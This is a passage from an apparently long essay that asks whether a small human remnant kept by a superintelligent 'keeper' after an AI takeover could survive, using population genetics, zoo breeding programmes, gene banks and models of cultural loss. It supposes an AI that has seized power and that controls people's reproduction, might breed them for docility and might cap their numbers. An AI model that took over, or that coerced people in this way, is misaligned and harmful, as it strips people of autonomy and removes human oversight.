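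Many popular accounts have since repeated the number 70, which is probably too low. Hey simulated 500 data sets from the fitted model, and for most of the nine stretches of DNA the real Native Americans were more varied than the simulated ones, which suggests a larger founding group. The model also put the split only about 7,000 years ago, thousands of years later than the oldest accepted sites. The sample left out speakers of Eskimo-Aleut and Na-Dené languages, whose ancestors may have arrived separately.

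Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, repeated the exercise with new data from ten Native Americans, ten Siberians and 15 Chinese people. Their estimate was about 250, but the data were compatible with anything from just over 100 to about 4,000. Earlier studies that they review range just as widely:

- 42 to 140, from 401 genetic markers;
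- about 450, from 50 short stretches of DNA;
- about 800, from more than 13,000 markers in people of mixed Latin American ancestry;
- 1,000 to 5,400, from a reanalysis of Hey's own data with different assumptions about later migration.

An effective size of 250 means at least several hundred people, counting children and childless adults. The founders may have crossed from Siberia in several groups over more than one season. Later migrants also reached the Americas, as the genetic links to Siberia show. The date of first arrival is still disputed. Lee (2026), in *DNA Puts Humans in the Americas*, reports on a review of the genetic evidence that puts it no earlier than 21,000 years ago, while Ben Potter, an archaeologist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, says most archaeologists prefer 16,000 to 14,000 years ago.

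New Zealand was settled much more recently, so archaeologists can say more about it. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Polynesian settlement 25,000 times, varying the arrival date, number of founders and growth rate. The study kept the runs that best matched the dated archaeological sites and the estimated population of 100,000 to 150,000 in 1769, when Europeans made lasting contact. The best runs began with about 500 people who arrived between 1233 and 1257 and whose numbers grew by about 1% a year. The simulations allowed at most 600 founders, so they can't rule out a larger group.

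The study used no DNA, but genetic estimates are compatible with it. In 1998, Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues used DNA inherited only from mothers to estimate that about 70 women founded the Māori population. A later recalculation with a more realistic model of population growth raised this to about 190, with a range of 170 to 230. A group with 190 women, as many men and some children would number about 500.

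Growth also kept the settlers' genetic losses small. Suppose the 500 of them had an effective size of 250. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, each generation would have been about 30% larger than the one before, so the heterozygosity formula gives a total loss of less than 1%. If their effective size had stayed at 250, they would have lost about 4% by 1769 and kept losing heterozygosity at the same rate after that.

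### Isolated peoples and inherited disease

Small founding groups affect their descendants' health, even when numbers recover. The Ashkenazi Jews are the best-studied case. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* estimates that their ancestors went through a bottleneck that began 41 generations (about 1,000 years) ago and lasted about 20 generations. The effective population size during the bottleneck was about 1,560, with a range of 1,360 to 1,750.

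The heterozygosity formula predicts a negligible loss of 0.6% over 20 generations at that size. But drift made some rare harmful mutations much more common, as it did among the Hutterites. About 1 in 30 Ashkenazi Jews carries a mutation for Tay–Sachs disease, about ten times the rate in most other populations. The disease destroys the nervous system of children who inherit two copies and usually kills them by the age of five. Heterozygosity is therefore a poor guide to the illnesses that a remnant's children would have, because a group could keep 99% of it and still end up with several serious diseases that were once rare.

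Finland shows the same thing in a population of millions. Small groups of families settled its north and east from the 16th century and had little contact with other people for generations. Nearly 40 rare inherited diseases are more common in Finland than elsewhere, and about one Finn in five carries a mutation for at least one of them. Cystic fibrosis, though, is rare there because few of the founders happened to carry it. Despite their inherited diseases, Finns are among the healthiest people in the world. In a population with modern medicine, founder diseases burden some families but don't threaten the group.

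Island peoples descend from far fewer founders. Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, was empty in 1790 when nine mutineers from HMS *Bounty* landed with about 18 Polynesians, most of them women. By 1800 only one of the 15 men was alive, and most of the others had been murdered. But the women had had more than 20 children, and the population grew by about 3% a year to nearly 200 in 1856. The anthropologist Harry Shapiro examined the islanders in the 1930s and found them healthy apart from their teeth. The population has since shrunk to about 50 because people moved to New Zealand and elsewhere, which members of a remnant could not do.

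Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, is more than 2,000 kilometres from its nearest inhabited neighbour. Most of its people descend from 15 settlers who arrived in the 19th century. In the 1850s several large families left, and the population fell from over 100 to 33. In 1885 a lifeboat went out to meet a passing ship and sank with 15 men aboard, which left the island with very few able-bodied men. More people left afterwards, and the population fell to about 60. The simulations of small groups allow for bad luck, but they usually treat each death as a separate random event, so they tend to miss accidents like this one, which kill a large share of a village's men at once.

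This history has harmed the islanders' health. One of the settlers carried a mutation that causes retinitis pigmentosa, a gradual loss of sight, in people with two copies. The disease affects about 1 in 4,000 people worldwide, but in the late 1960s four of the island's 240 people had it. The mutation began as one of the settlers' 30 copies of the gene. If it had stayed at that frequency and people had married at random, the chance of inheriting two copies would have been 1 in 900, which gives about 0.3 expected cases. Drift and marriages between relatives account for the additional cases. Asthma is also very common, and in the 1990s doctors found some sign of it in more than half of the islanders they examined.

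Still, the community on Tristan da Cunha has lasted for about 200 years, or eight generations, with roughly 250 people at most times since the middle of the 20th century. But that is short compared with the thousands of years over which inbreeding does the most harm. Tristan was also never completely isolated. A few outsiders married in, and when the volcano erupted in 1961, ships took everyone to Britain, where they stayed for two years.

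### Populations that stayed small

Few human groups have stayed both small and isolated for thousands of years. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* describes one that did, in what is now Morocco. The DNA of a person who lived there about 7,600 years ago closely resembles that of people who lived in the same region 15,000 years ago, with no sign of substantial mixing with people from across the Mediterranean in between. These people had very low genetic diversity and many long stretches where both copies of their DNA were identical, a sign of small numbers and long isolation. They survived for at least 7,000 years, until farmers from Iberia, and later herders from the Levant, arrived and mixed with them.

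This may be the most encouraging human case for a remnant that never grows, because it shows that people with low genetic diversity can last about 300 generations without medicine. But the estimate is of genetic diversity, and the group's headcount is unknown. There may have been several thousand people in many bands spread over a large region, who would have been far safer from local disasters than people in a single village or shelter.

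The Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for much longer, several hundred thousand years, with an effective population size of perhaps a few thousand. They died out about 40,000 years ago. One woman, known from a toe bone found in Denisova Cave in Siberia, had parents as closely related as half-siblings. A man from Grotte Mandrin in France, one of the last Neanderthals, belonged to a group that seems to have had no contact with others for about 50,000 years, though other Neanderthals lived within a couple of weeks' walk. But the genome of a Neanderthal woman from Vindija Cave in Croatia, who lived about 50,000 years ago, shows no sign that her parents were closely related.

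Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated in 2016 that Neanderthals were at least 40% less fit than modern humans because mildly harmful mutations had built up in their small population. The estimate comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about the effects of mutations, but it matches the theory, in which an effective size of a few thousand is close to the point where harmful mutations outpace helpful ones. Neanderthals lived with that burden for a very long time. They disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe, and researchers disagree about whether the cause was competition, disease, absorption into the larger population or chance. A population with no rivals might have lasted longer.

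The clearest case of a fully sealed population is the woolly mammoths of Wrangel Island, north of Siberia. Rising seas cut the island off about 10,000 years ago, and mammoths survived there for about 6,000 years after they had vanished from the mainland. A 2024 analysis of 21 mammoth genomes from the island and the mainland showed that the island population descended from at most eight breeding animals, grew to 200 to 300 within about 20 generations, and stayed at that size for the rest of its existence, around 200 mammoth generations. The same number of human generations would span about 5,000 years.

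The mammoths never recovered their lost diversity. At an effective size of 250, a population loses a third of its remaining heterozygosity over 200 generations, and the genomes show steady inbreeding. The most harmful mutations slowly became rarer, presumably through purging, while moderately harmful ones built up. But the researchers saw no collapse in numbers in the genomes, which date from almost up to the extinction, and concluded that something sudden, such as a disease, a fire or a run of bad weather, probably killed the last mammoths. A keeper that prevented such disasters would have removed the most likely cause of the extinction, but the slower genetic threat would have remained.

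### From history to a remnant

The table puts the cases side by side. Ne marks an effective size, and the other figures are headcounts.

| Group | Smallest size | Newcomers afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ancestors 930,000 years ago (disputed) | Ne 1,280 | Unknown | Grew into everyone alive |
| People who left Africa | Ne about 2,100 | Some, including Neanderthals | Billions of descendants |
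| First Americans | Ne about 250, possibly up to 4,000 | Some | Spread over two continents |
| First New Zealanders | About 500 | Few before 1769 | 100,000 or more by 1769 |
| Ashkenazi Jews | Ne about 1,560 | Some | Millions of descendants |
| Pitcairn | About 27 | A few | Nearly 200 by 1856, about 50 now |
| Tristan da Cunha | 15 settlers | A few | About 250 now |
| Wrangel mammoths | At most 8 breeding animals | None | Grew to Ne 200–300, stayed there, and died out after 6,000 years |

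All the human groups in the table survived, because geneticists can only sample people who have living descendants or who left well-preserved bones. If 100 bands of 200 people had set out for new land and 95 had died out, we would learn from the DNA of living people only about the five that made it, and it would look as if small groups usually do well. The evidence on health is biased in the same way, because a group whose founders happened to carry worse mutations is less likely to have lasted long enough for a doctor to examine it.

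Archaeologists have also found small settlements that did not last. When the mutineers landed on Pitcairn, they found the remains of an earlier Polynesian settlement that had lasted for centuries and then vanished, probably after trade with its neighbours stopped. Polynesians had also settled more than a dozen other Pacific islands and then abandoned them or died out there before Europeans came. The Norse colony in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and lasted for about 450 years before it disappeared in the 15th century. Some of these people may have left rather than died, but colonies of a few hundred or a couple of thousand people often failed to survive.

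The Americas may hold another example. At White Sands in New Mexico, people left footprints about 23,000 years ago, before the earliest date that the genetic review allows for the ancestors of living Native Americans. The researchers who wrote the review told Lee that people from that time might belong to a lineage that has not been found yet, that nearly died out, or that is rare in Native Americans today. *The shaping of human diversity*, a review of the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, adds that the fossil record is too incomplete to identify all the periods in which populations changed or became extinct. A great many populations probably died out before writing existed, and they are the hardest to count.

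Historical successes are good evidence that a few hundred people can found a lasting population, but poor evidence of how often they do, because many failures are missing from the record. This bias is less of a reason for pessimism about a kept remnant. Storms, hunger, violence and the loss of trading partners probably ended most of the colonies that disappeared, and a keeper could protect against all of these. The better-off survivors would then be a closer comparison for the remnant.

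Growth is the more important difference. Most of the groups that did well were small for a short time and then had land to grow into. A capped remnant would have no room to grow. The closest cases are the ancient Moroccans, the Neanderthals, the mammoths and the Tasmanians, several thousand people who were cut off from everyone else for about 10,000 years. All lasted thousands of years, but the Moroccans and the Tasmanians had whole regions to live in, and the mammoths, the only group as small as a few hundred, are extinct.

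A remnant could start with more genetic variation than most of these groups, because takeover survivors could come from anywhere. The Māori settlers came from islands whose own founders had already been through several bottlenecks, and the first Americans came from one part of Asia. A few hundred people drawn at random from all over the world would have more variation than any founding group in the table outside Africa. Survivors from a single valley, or close relatives who happened to be in the same shelter, would not have this advantage.

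## How a keeper could maintain a small population's genes

Zoos have run breeding programmes for small, closed populations of endangered animals since the 1980s, and their methods would also work on people. With these methods, a keeper could roughly halve the rate at which a group loses genetic variation, but it would have to decide who had children with whom. A store of frozen sperm would do far more, letting about 80 people keep as much variation over 10,000 years as about 45,000 people could without one.

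### The zoos' target

Most programmes aim to keep 90% of the founding population's gene diversity (another name for heterozygosity) for 100 years. According to *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis*, the target is 90% because a population that keeps 90% of its original ability to respond to natural selection should still be able to evolve. The 100-year period has a less scientific origin. Zoo's Print's *Time is running out!* (2012) recounts that zoos first planned for 200 years, because they hoped the human population would have stopped growing by then and left room for wildlife to recover. A few years later they decided this was too difficult and cut the period to 100 years, partly because they expected gene banks for wild animals to be working by then.

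A remnant has no wild population to rejoin, so 100 years would be an odd limit for planning. It would also be an easy target, because drift acts once per generation and 100 years is only four human generations. By the heterozygosity formula, an effective size of 19 would keep 90% of the starting heterozygosity that long. Keeping 90% for 1,000 years takes an effective size of about 190, and for 10,000 years about 1,900.

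### Founders and pairs

A programme starts with founders who are as unrelated as possible and tries to keep each founder's genes equally common. Suppose 100 people found a remnant, but five of them have so many descendants that they supply half its genes, while the other 95 supply the rest in equal shares. The group has only as much gene diversity as one founded by 19 people who contributed equally.

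Zoos keep a family tree of every animal and use it to calculate kinship. *The impact of assumptions about founder relationships* (Rudnick and Lacy, 2008) defines the kinship of two individuals as the chance that two copies of a gene, one drawn from each, descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. Kinship is 1/4 for siblings and 1/16 for first cousins, and it equals the inbreeding coefficient of any child the two have together. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with every living member of the population, including itself.

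If one couple has eight children and an unrelated couple has two, each of the eight has a mean kinship of 0.225 and each of the two has 0.075. The average for all ten is 0.195, so the children keep 80.5% of the gene diversity of the population their parents came from. They would have kept 85% if each couple had had five children. A zoo would try to get more offspring from the two than from the eight.

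Zoos also pair animals with similar mean kinships. If an animal with rare genes mates with one from an overrepresented family, later attempts to spread the rare genes will spread the common ones too. *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*, about a rare English horse breed, cites research in which managing by mean kinship preserved more diversity than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding, in simulations and in fruit flies.

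Giving everyone the least related partner available goes wrong after a generation. *Optimizing mating strategies to maximize genetic diversity in the mhorr gazelle*, a 2026 study of a critically endangered antelope, found that strategies of this kind were the best at first and mostly the worst in the long run. A few animals from rare families are the least related partner for almost all the others, so the next generation consists largely of siblings and half-siblings. Those animals are not very inbred themselves, but the diversity lost in producing them doesn't come back.

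A keeper could do better than zoos by sequencing everyone's DNA. Zoos rely on family trees, which start with the founders and so don't show how closely related the founders were. Nobody knew this for the founders of the zoo population of black-footed ferrets, for example.

### Equal family sizes

Unequal families speed up drift, and equal families slow it down. If the population stays the same size, the formula is

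Ne = (4N − 2) / (V + 2)

where N is the number of potential parents and V is the variance in how many children each has. *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size* credits it to the geneticists Motoo Kimura and James Crow. For 500 potential parents it gives:

| Variance in children per parent (V) | What it means | Ne |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Some have large families and many have none | 250 |
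| 2 | Families differ only by chance | 500 |
| 0 | Everyone has exactly two children | 999 |

The effective size can't go much above 1,000 because half the drift in the middle row is unrelated to family size. Each child gets one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a parent with two children has a one-in-four chance of not passing on a particular copy.

*Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* gives a version of the formula with separate variances for fathers' and mothers' numbers of children. If every woman had exactly two children and men's numbers still varied by chance, the effective size would be about 670, compared with 500 if both varied by chance and 1,000 if neither varied.

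Making families equal in size also removes much of natural selection, because people with slightly harmful mutations no longer have fewer children than others. Over tens of thousands of years, a group with equal families and an effective size of 1,000 would therefore be less protected from mutational meltdown than a group with the same effective size and ordinary families. The keeper could make up for this by screening embryos, but that would mean controlling people's reproduction even more.

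### Splitting the group

Drift is random, so separate groups lose different versions of genes. Suppose a keeper splits a remnant into ten villages that never mix. Eventually everybody in a village has the same version of every gene, but the villages differ from one another and together permanently keep 90% of the original gene diversity. A single population of the same total size would eventually lose nearly all of it, apart from what new mutations put back.

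If the villagers became completely inbred, the estimate of 0.7 lethal equivalents implies that about half of all their children would die, before counting reduced fertility. To limit inbreeding, zoos propose occasionally moving an animal between groups. Leus, Traylor-Holzer and Lacy (2011), in *Genetic and demographic population management in zoos and aquariums*, warn that moving two or more animals per generation cancels the genetic benefit of keeping the groups separate, while leaving each group more inbred than one large population would be. The benefit also disappears if any of the groups die out.

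The villages in *World ships* would be too well connected to preserve extra diversity in this way. Very isolated villages make sense mainly for a keeper that values human genes more than human lives. For a keeper that cared about the people, limiting epidemics is a better reason to split them up.

### What these methods have achieved

The black-footed ferret is one of the best-documented cases. Disease reduced the species to one population in Wyoming, according to Wisely, Ryder and colleagues (2015) in *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration*. Wildlife agencies caught the last 18 animals, and seven of them became the ancestors of every ferret born over the next three decades. More than 25 years of pairing by mean kinship preserved 86% of the founders' gene diversity, and most of the loss probably happened in the first few generations. There are now about 650 ferrets, according to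 vonHoldt, James and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving conservation*.

Black-footed ferrets still do badly in the wild, mainly because of plague and a lack of habitat. Koshmrl's October 2026 report is headlined *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere*, though one site in Wyoming is doing fairly well. A keeper would have more control over disease and habitat than wildlife agencies do.

The California condor fell to 22 birds in 1982. When agencies caught the last wild one in 1987, there were 27, and keepers paired them to preserve all 14 genetic lines, as Animal People's *Sending out the dove* (1997) reports. The population reached 134 ten years later and now exceeds 500. Przewalski's horse died out in the wild in the 1960s. Its population today numbers in the thousands and descends from about a dozen wild-caught founders.

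A population's numbers can recover while its genes get worse. *Persistent Genomic Erosion in Whooping Cranes Despite Demographic Recovery*, published in 2025, found this in cranes that conservationists had brought back from very low numbers. Most zoo programmes also fall short of their goals. Reviews cited in Zoo's Print found that at most half of the managed populations were sustainable, and far fewer by stricter criteria. The reasons included animals that wouldn't breed, too little space, and coordinators who worked as volunteers. A superintelligence would have no trouble finding space or staff, but it might have trouble getting people to breed, since they would be at least as likely as animals to refuse an assigned partner.

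### Gene banks

Small populations recover best when outsiders join them. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas among the last 20 to 25 Florida panthers, which had heart defects and were having fewer young. The defects became less common, and the population grew to between 100 and 160. Conservationists call this genetic rescue. A human remnant would have no outside population to draw on, but a keeper could freeze sperm, eggs, embryos or skin cells in advance.

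Ferret breeders have used sperm frozen for 10 to 20 years, with modest results, because sperm only helps if somebody collected it from the right males. The larger gain came from cells that the San Diego Zoo had frozen from Willa, a female who died in 1988 without living descendants. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Innovative cloning advancements* (2024) reports that these cells held three times as much unique variation as an average living ferret.

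Scientists put nuclei from Willa's cells into domestic ferret eggs and produced three clones. One of them, Antonia, had kits in 2024, and four more litters followed in 2025. Revive & Restore, the nonprofit behind the project, reports in *Five Years Later* that 15 ferrets in the breeding population carry Willa's genes, which makes her the species' eighth founder after more than 30 years.

*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, less than 1–3% of transferred cloned embryos lead to a live birth. Experimental treatments have raised this to about 23% in mice and cattle. Clones die around birth more often than other animals, but those that survive usually live normally. Of the 42 species and subspecies with information on fertility, 40 produced fertile clones.

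At a 2% success rate, one human clone would take about 50 embryo transfers, each into a woman's womb unless the keeper had built an artificial one. A keeper with frozen sperm and eggs wouldn't need to clone anyone. Cloning would matter mostly for people who died in the takeover, if the keeper had preserved their body cells but not their sperm or eggs.

Governments have started to build such banks for animals. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service agreed to work with Colossal Biosciences, a company that tries to recreate extinct species, on preserving genetic material from the roughly 2,300 species that American law protects. Fertility clinics already routinely freeze human sperm, eggs and embryos.

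### Gene editing

Editing could remove a founder's disease mutation from everyone who inherited it. vonHoldt and colleagues, two of whom work for Colossal, see this as a future use in endangered species. They warn that the editing tools sometimes change the wrong stretch of DNA, and that one gene often affects several traits, so a change that improves disease resistance might reduce growth or fertility. Some of these problems may appear only after the edited animals have grown up, so trying this in people would mean experimenting on children.

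Gene editing is a poor way to restore lost variation, because two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA. Thompson (2026) reports in *Babies of Extinct Beast Born 10,000 Years After Species Died Out* that Colossal's "dire wolves", first announced in 2025, are grey wolves with 20 edits, and that the latest pups are clones of one another. A single frozen sperm contains half of a man's genetic variation, already in working order.

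### An example with 5,000 people

Suppose a keeper holds a remnant at 5,000 people who live for about 80 years and have children at about 25, so about 1,560 people are born in each generation. The table shows how much heterozygosity the group loses under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Ne | Lost after 1,000 years | Lost after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mating, very unequal families (V = 6) | 780 | 2.5% | 23% |
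| Natural mating, families differ by chance (V = 2) | 1,560 | 1.3% | 12% |
| Managed mating, two children each (V = 0) | 3,120 | 0.6% | 6% |
| Managed mating, and one child in ten from banked sperm | 3,120 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Natural mating (V = 2), and one child in ten from banked sperm | 1,560 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last two rows treat the bank as a very large population that sends migrants. By Wright's formula for that situation, the loss is about 1/(1 + 4 × Ne × m), where m is the share of the group's genes that comes from the bank each generation. If one child in ten has a banked father, m is 5%. The loss reaches this level after a few hundred years and stays there for as long as the bank lasts.

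Managed mating saves less than 1 percentage point of heterozygosity over 1,000 years in a population this size. Over longer periods, the bank with natural mating preserves far more than managed mating without a bank. The keeper might not have to force anyone to use the bank. About one man in seven was infertile in Marin's simulated crew, so if the affected couples chose donor sperm, they would have roughly one in ten of the children born.

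### How few living people a bank would need

A keeper that relied entirely on the bank could manage with a tiny group. Suppose every child has a frozen father, and the bank is so large that no two fathers are related. Two children can then share recent ancestry only through their mothers. If there are M mothers in each generation and their families differ by chance, the average kinship k between any two children settles where

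k = ¼ × (1/(2M) + k)

The quarter is the chance that gene copies drawn from two children both came from their mothers. Those copies are the same if the children share a mother and inherited the same copy from her, and they can also be the same if the children's mothers were related. The solution is k = 1/(6M). With 50 mothers per generation, the group permanently loses about 0.3% of the bank's gene diversity, and with 12 mothers about 1.4%. A group with 12 mothers and 12 men born per generation has about 80 people. Without a bank, keeping the loss to 1.4% for 10,000 years would take an effective population size of about 14,000, or about 45,000 people with ordinary families.

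The arithmetic leaves out the small set of genes in mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy. Sperm don't pass these genes on. In a group with 50 mothers per generation, everyone's mitochondria would probably come from a single founding woman after about 2,500 years, unless the keeper had also banked eggs or embryos. Wisely and colleagues noted that in wild animals, freezing eggs and embryos had worked less well than freezing sperm, but it already works in humans.

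Frozen cells also may not last forever. *Maintaining Animal Diversity Offsite*, a 1987 report from an advisory office of the US Congress, gives properly frozen sperm and embryos an expected life of hundreds of years. If the sperm lasted 500 years, and the keeper refilled the bank each time with sperm from the 50 men born in that generation, the bank would lose about 1.3% of its diversity at each refill and more than a fifth in 10,000 years. The keeper could avoid this loss by growing new cells from the frozen ones, or by storing the DNA sequences as data and writing them back into cells, though nobody can yet write a whole human genome into a cell.

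A gene bank removes the genetic reason to keep thousands of people alive, and with artificial wombs the keeper would need no living people. A keeper that still kept thousands would have some other reason, such as wanting a society.

### Adaptation to captivity

Leus and colleagues report that captive mammals, fish and insects have also adapted to captivity. Animals that do well in an enclosure have more young, and their descendants may survive less well in the wild. The two most effective remedies are to breed for fewer generations in captivity and to split the population into small groups, since natural selection works better in large ones. Frozen sperm from the founders would reduce the number of generations by bringing back genes that had never been through captivity.

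Natural selection could work in the same way in people, though it would favour different traits. Suppose people who are comfortable with confinement have slightly more children, so that the average parent is 0.1 standard deviations more comfortable with it than the average person. If genes account for 40% of the differences between people in this trait, a typical figure for personality, the average rises by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. After 1,000 years it has risen by 1.6 standard deviations, and the average person is more comfortable with confinement than about 95% of the founders were. This assumes that selection never weakens and genetic variation doesn't run out, so it is closer to an upper estimate.

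A keeper that chose parents for their docility could change the population much faster. Soviet geneticists began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few decades many of the foxes sought out human company as dogs do. A keeper that preferred docile humans would have no reason to prevent this change, but one that wanted to keep humans as they were before the takeover would have to guard against it. Keeping family sizes equal would help, because no trait could then lead people to have more children.

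### What a keeper could leave to people

The full zoo method would be hard on people. The keeper would choose each person's partner, or at least the other parent of their children, and require exactly two children from everyone who could have them. Zoos also sometimes cull the offspring of overrepresented animals or take those offspring out of the breeding group, according to *Can sexual selection theory inform genetic management of captive populations?* In the smallest bank-based group, no living man would be the biological father of any child.

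Larger groups need much less of this. The table shows heterozygosity lost in 1,000 years, with the same lifespans as before.

| People | Free choice | Two children each | Free choice, and one child in ten from banked sperm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35% | 19% | 10% |
| 500 | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 4% | 2% | 1% |

At 150 people, the keeper would have to choose between heavy genetic losses, control over family size and a gene bank that supplied well over a tenth of the children. At 1,500, people could choose their family sizes freely and meet the zoos' 90% target for more than 2,000 years without help. Inherited diseases would still be a problem, but advice can deal with many of them without compulsion. Voluntary testing for Tay–Sachs mutations, which began in the 1970s, has cut the number of affected babies born to Ashkenazi Jews in North America by more than 90%.

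A group held at a fixed number, however large or small, can't have more births than deaths, so somebody has to limit total births, even if couples can trade places or take turns. That limit has no genetic purpose and would exist only because the keeper was unwilling to give people more room.

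## What culture a few thousand or a few million people could carry

Most skills, languages and customs last only if each generation learns them from the one before, whereas frozen sperm can preserve genes for centuries. A few thousand people could pass on a handful of languages and a good many crafts, but these would be a small part of what humans now know. A few million could keep nearly every living language if a keeper chose them for that purpose, but they probably couldn't run modern industry without help.

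The Northern Aché, an Indigenous people of Paraguay, show how basic the losses can be. They number about 800, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025). ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) reports that the anthropologist Kim Hill spent more than 120 months living among them between 1977 and 2020 and never saw anyone dance or heard anyone sing to a baby. Parents calmed babies with funny faces and playful speech. The Northern Aché had also lost farming, shamanism and the ability to make fire, so they kept sticks burning. The Southern Aché still dance and play flutes. Hill and colleagues think these losses probably happened when the population fell sharply, but dance and lullabies may have disappeared later, when the group moved onto reservations and gave up its puberty ceremonies and hunting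 magic.

### How a small group loses skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, showed how a fall in numbers could cause losses like these even if nobody became less clever. In the model, everyone in the younger generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the older one. Most fall short, but a few do better, by luck or through a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. With more learners, somebody is more likely to match or beat the person they copied.

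Two quantities describe each skill. α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. If N people are learning, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is a constant that comes with the Gumbel distribution. The skill improves when the result is positive and decays when it is negative. It holds steady at the critical number of learners, which is

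N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

When α/β is 7, about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied, and a group needs about 620 learners to maintain the skill. When α/β is 9, only one in 8,100 does, and the group needs about 4,550. A group with 1,000 learners would improve at the first skill by about 0.5β per generation and get worse at the second by about 1.5β per generation.

The number of learners is much smaller than the number of people. Henrich estimates that 4,000 Tasmanians included about 800 learners of any one skill, because men and women learned different things, and children and old people didn't take up new skills. At that proportion, the first skill needs a population of about 3,100 and the second about 23,000, so a remnant of 5,000 would keep only the first. A remnant of 5 million would have a million learners, enough to keep a skill with a ratio of 14.4, at which only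 one learner in 1.8 million beats the master.

The ratios of 7 and 9 are only examples. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure α and β for real tools by experiment. Without such measurements, we can't use the model to work out whether violin making needs 600 learners or 60,000.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had such a small toolkit. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes.

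Some of the gap seems due to loss. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish had once supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate, but fish bones disappear from sites all over the island about 3,800 years ago. Climate is a poor explanation, because people in Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder place with similar prey and had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

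Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly all of this. They argue that bone points are the only objects Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and kept a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. All of these are harder to learn than making a bone point, but in Henrich's model the hardest skills should decay first.

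One archaeologist has also argued that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that his argument doesn't depend on fishing in particular, since it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never learned to fish. That may be true for explaining Tasmania, but a remnant would start with modern skills and could only lose them, and a people's failure to invent something is weak evidence of how fast they would forget it.

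The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania itself. The case is also less gloomy than its reputation, because about 4,000 people with no outside contact kept a working culture going for some 10,000 years, roughly twice as long as writing has existed.

The model's main assumption is also disputed. Vaesen and colleagues say that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size then makes no difference to skill. Henrich had partly addressed this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change more slowly but the critical number of learners stays the same. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people in many societies learn from their parents first, then switch if they see somebody better. Population size stops mattering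 only if nobody ever switches, which is hard to believe of any human group.

### Fishing tools and computer games

The best evidence that smaller isolated groups have simpler tools comes from the Pacific. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tool that ten island peoples used around the time of early European contact. They also scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

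| Island or island group | People | Kinds of fishing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | 19 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and between five and six times as many kinds of tool. The Trobriand Islands don't fit the pattern well, and with only ten cases, one or two could change the result. Dwight Read, an anthropologist who has criticised the model for years, argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support it.

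Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as how risky the environment was. Only two found that size mattered. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other was *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a study of 45 groups of farmers and herders led by Vaesen's co-author Mark Collard. Several of the six negative results came from hunter-gatherers. Henrich and colleagues object that hunter-gatherers swap ideas with their neighbours, so the size of one group doesn't show how many people share its knowledge.

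If that objection is right, the Pacific islands are the better guide to a remnant, because a remnant would have no neighbours. Vaesen and colleagues also suggest that larger societies might have better tools because they have more specialists, and neither positive study checked for this. It hardly matters which explanation is correct for a remnant, which would have both fewer learners and fewer specialists.

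Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in a 2013 laboratory experiment with 366 male students, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students played a computer game for 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then learn from others in their group. By the last round, nobody was still making nets in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

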